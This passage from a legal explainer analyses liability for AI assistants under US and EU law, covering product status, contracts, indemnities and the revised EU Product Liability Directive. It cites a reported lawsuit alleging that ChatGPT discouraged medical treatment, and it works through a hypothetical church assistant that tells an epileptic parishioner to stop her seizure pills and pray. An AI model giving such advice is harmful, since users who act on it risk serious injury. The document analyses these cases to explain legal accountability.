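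The closest real dispute began in July 2026, when a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. The advice often came with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* quotes one line: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail."

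ChatGPT is a general assistant, and it probably picked up the religious tone from its user rather than from OpenAI's instructions. If so, the pastor's complaint is about flattery or personalization. A vendor that had written the tone into a system prompt would find it harder to call the answer unexpected.

### Whether an assistant is a product

An injured person can rely on strict liability only if the assistant counts as a product. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas in books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software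 might resemble the charts.

An assistant resembles both. In *Garcia*, the court treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the court also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. This could expose model developers to liability, though *Garcia* settled before any final ruling on it.

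In October 2026, OpenAI argued in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No ruling in 2026 appears to have settled the question.

If the assistant is a product, the injured person can allege a failure to warn or a defective design. Proving a defective design usually means showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Value customization often makes that alternative easy to describe. The vendor of the church assistant could have added the instruction "Never advise anyone to stop prescribed medicine" and kept the rest of its religious content. The vendor should also test the instruction, since models don't always follow them. A claimant who argues that the vendor should have built a secular assistant has a much weaker case, because that would be a different product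 and the argument attacks the assistant's religious message.

### Contracts and vendors that cannot pay

The companies behind an assistant divide the risk through contracts. A usage policy lists what the model developer forbids. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, prohibits tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as "our pastors review every topic". An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain lawsuits.

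Bloomberg Government advises AI companies to prohibit high-risk uses such as mental health and to require clients to indemnify them for lawsuits over the clients' own modifications. A developer that follows this advice passes the legal cost of customization to the vendor, which may try to pass it on to a parish. The parish should read the contract carefully before agreeing.

None of these clauses binds an outsider such as Keene, who signed nothing. Users have usually agreed to terms, which often exclude warranties and cap damages at a small sum. American courts can refuse to enforce such limits, particularly for physical injuries, but results vary by state. European Union rules on digital services require an assistant sold to consumers to match the contract and what buyers can reasonably expect, although national law decides what damages they can claim.

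An indemnity is also worth only what the vendor can pay. Suppose a user wins $500,000 from a parish, and the vendor has promised to cover the parish's losses. The vendor has $40,000 in the bank and an insurance policy that pays up to $100,000. The parish recovers at most $140,000 and must pay the other $360,000 itself. American insurers have had standard wording for excluding AI since January 2026, and if the vendor's policy has such an exclusion, the parish recovers only $40,000. A careful parish would therefore ask for proof of insurance that covers the assistant's answers.

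### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. One of them, as Tran describes it, would stop states from making a developer pay when someone else uses its model to break the law. The framework has no legal force by itself, and Congress does not appear to have enacted the recommendation by early December 2026. By contrast, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims in federal court.

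If Congress adopted the rule, it would help a model developer most when a user commits a crime, as in the Florida State cases. It would help much less against the pastor's claim, because asking for medical advice is lawful.

Customization makes it harder to separate a developer's own conduct from a third party's. If a vendor instructs a model to give illegal medical advice, the developer can call the vendor a third party, but the injured user can reply that the developer built a model that obeys such instructions. Tran expects states to respond to a broad federal rule by writing narrow, specific design duties, because courts might treat vaguer duties as imposing liability for other people's conduct.

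### The EU's new product rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for the EU part of what is debated in the United States. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Member states must write the new rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive itself against a company.

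The injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its presentation, its foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is meant for, so a church assistant for elderly parishioners may have to meet a higher standard than one for theologians. The damage can be physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or loss of private property or data, but not harm to reputation.

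The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence such as the system prompt, and the court can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

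An important open question is whether the new directive covers wrong advice from an assistant. According to its recitals, information is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the 1985 rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make a printed newspaper defective. The Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. Vendors will argue that an assistant's answer is the same kind of advice. Claimants can reply that the software generated the answer, and that a failure in how it generates answers is a defect in the software. The claimants' reading seems better, because the directive would otherwise cover AI assistants but exclude most of what they do.

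Claims based on fault, including defamation and most claims against a parish, still depend on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Prayer in place of medication

Suppose the vendor of the church assistant instructs it, "When members ask about illness, encourage them to rely on prayer." Karen, a parishioner with epilepsy, asks whether she still needs her seizure pills if she trusts God. The assistant answers, "Lay them aside and pray." She stops taking them, has a seizure and falls down the stairs. Her losses are $400,000. Two weeks earlier, another parishioner had shown the pastor a similar answer, and the pastor had done nothing.

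#### Under American law

Karen's strongest claim is against the vendor, which sold the assistant commercially, wrote the instruction and could have foreseen that a sick user would act on it. The court can ask whether a careful company would let software tell epileptics to stop their pills, but it may not decide whether prayer heals or whether Lutherans should take medicine. The vendor will probably argue free speech and cite the mushroom case, so Karen should base her claim on the missing safeguard rather than on the religious message.

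She must also prove that she would have kept taking the pills if she had not received the assistant's answer. As an adult, she may bear part of the blame. In *Lundman v. McKown* (1995), a Minnesota court upheld damages against a diabetic boy's mother and stepfather and the Christian Science practitioner they had hired to pray for him, but not against their church. The case supports liability for harmful spiritual care, but it involved a child who could not choose for himself.

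The model developer has a stronger defense if its model normally refers people to a doctor and the vendor's instruction overrode that. American law generally holds a component maker liable only if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the defective product. It also helps the developer if its usage policy bans unsupervised medical advice. If the vendor had written only "answer as a Lutheran", and the model had produced the advice to stop the pills without further instruction, Karen would have a more plausible claim that the model was defective.

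The parish did not build the assistant, and if it offers the assistant free, it is probably not a commercial seller subject to strict liability. But a court could find that the parish was careless to keep recommending the assistant after the earlier complaint, and it could do so without judging any religious doctrine. Some states protect charities from such claims, and Massachusetts caps many of them at $20,000.

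Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the vendor, 15% to the parish and 25% to Karen:

- Vendor: 60% × $400,000 = $240,000
- Parish: 15% × $400,000 = $60,000

If the vendor has only $50,000 and no insurance, and state law makes each defendant pay only its own share, Karen receives $110,000. In a state that makes defendants jointly responsible, the parish could owe the vendor's missing $190,000 too, unless a cap protects it. (Colorado's rule on dividing fault, described earlier, applies to discrimination cases, not injuries like Karen's.)

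#### Under EU law

Now suppose that Karen lives in Bavaria and the vendor first offered this assistant in January 2027. The vendor is the manufacturer under the new directive. Karen doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless, and its terms of service cannot limit her claim. If the court accepts that a harmful answer can reveal a defect in software, she has a good case, because a person with epilepsy is entitled to expect that a product for parishioners won't tell her to stop treatment. National law may still reduce her compensation if she was careless herself.

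The model developer is liable alongside the vendor if the model was a defective component. The developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, and the vendor's sentence about prayer is good evidence of that here. If the model was defective anyway, Karen can claim the whole amount from the developer, so she could still be compensated if the vendor is bankrupt. An open-weight model released outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that builds it into a paid assistant is still liable for the result.

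The parish normally faces only a claim under German fault law, where the ignored complaint would again be the main evidence. Renaming the assistant "Ask St. Anne's" would be risky because the Product Liability Directive can treat an organization that puts its own name on a product as the manufacturer. The parish could respond that it offered the assistant as part of its ministry and not commercially, but this would be harder to argue if it charged for access. The new name alone would not make the parish a provider with high-risk duties under the AI Act.
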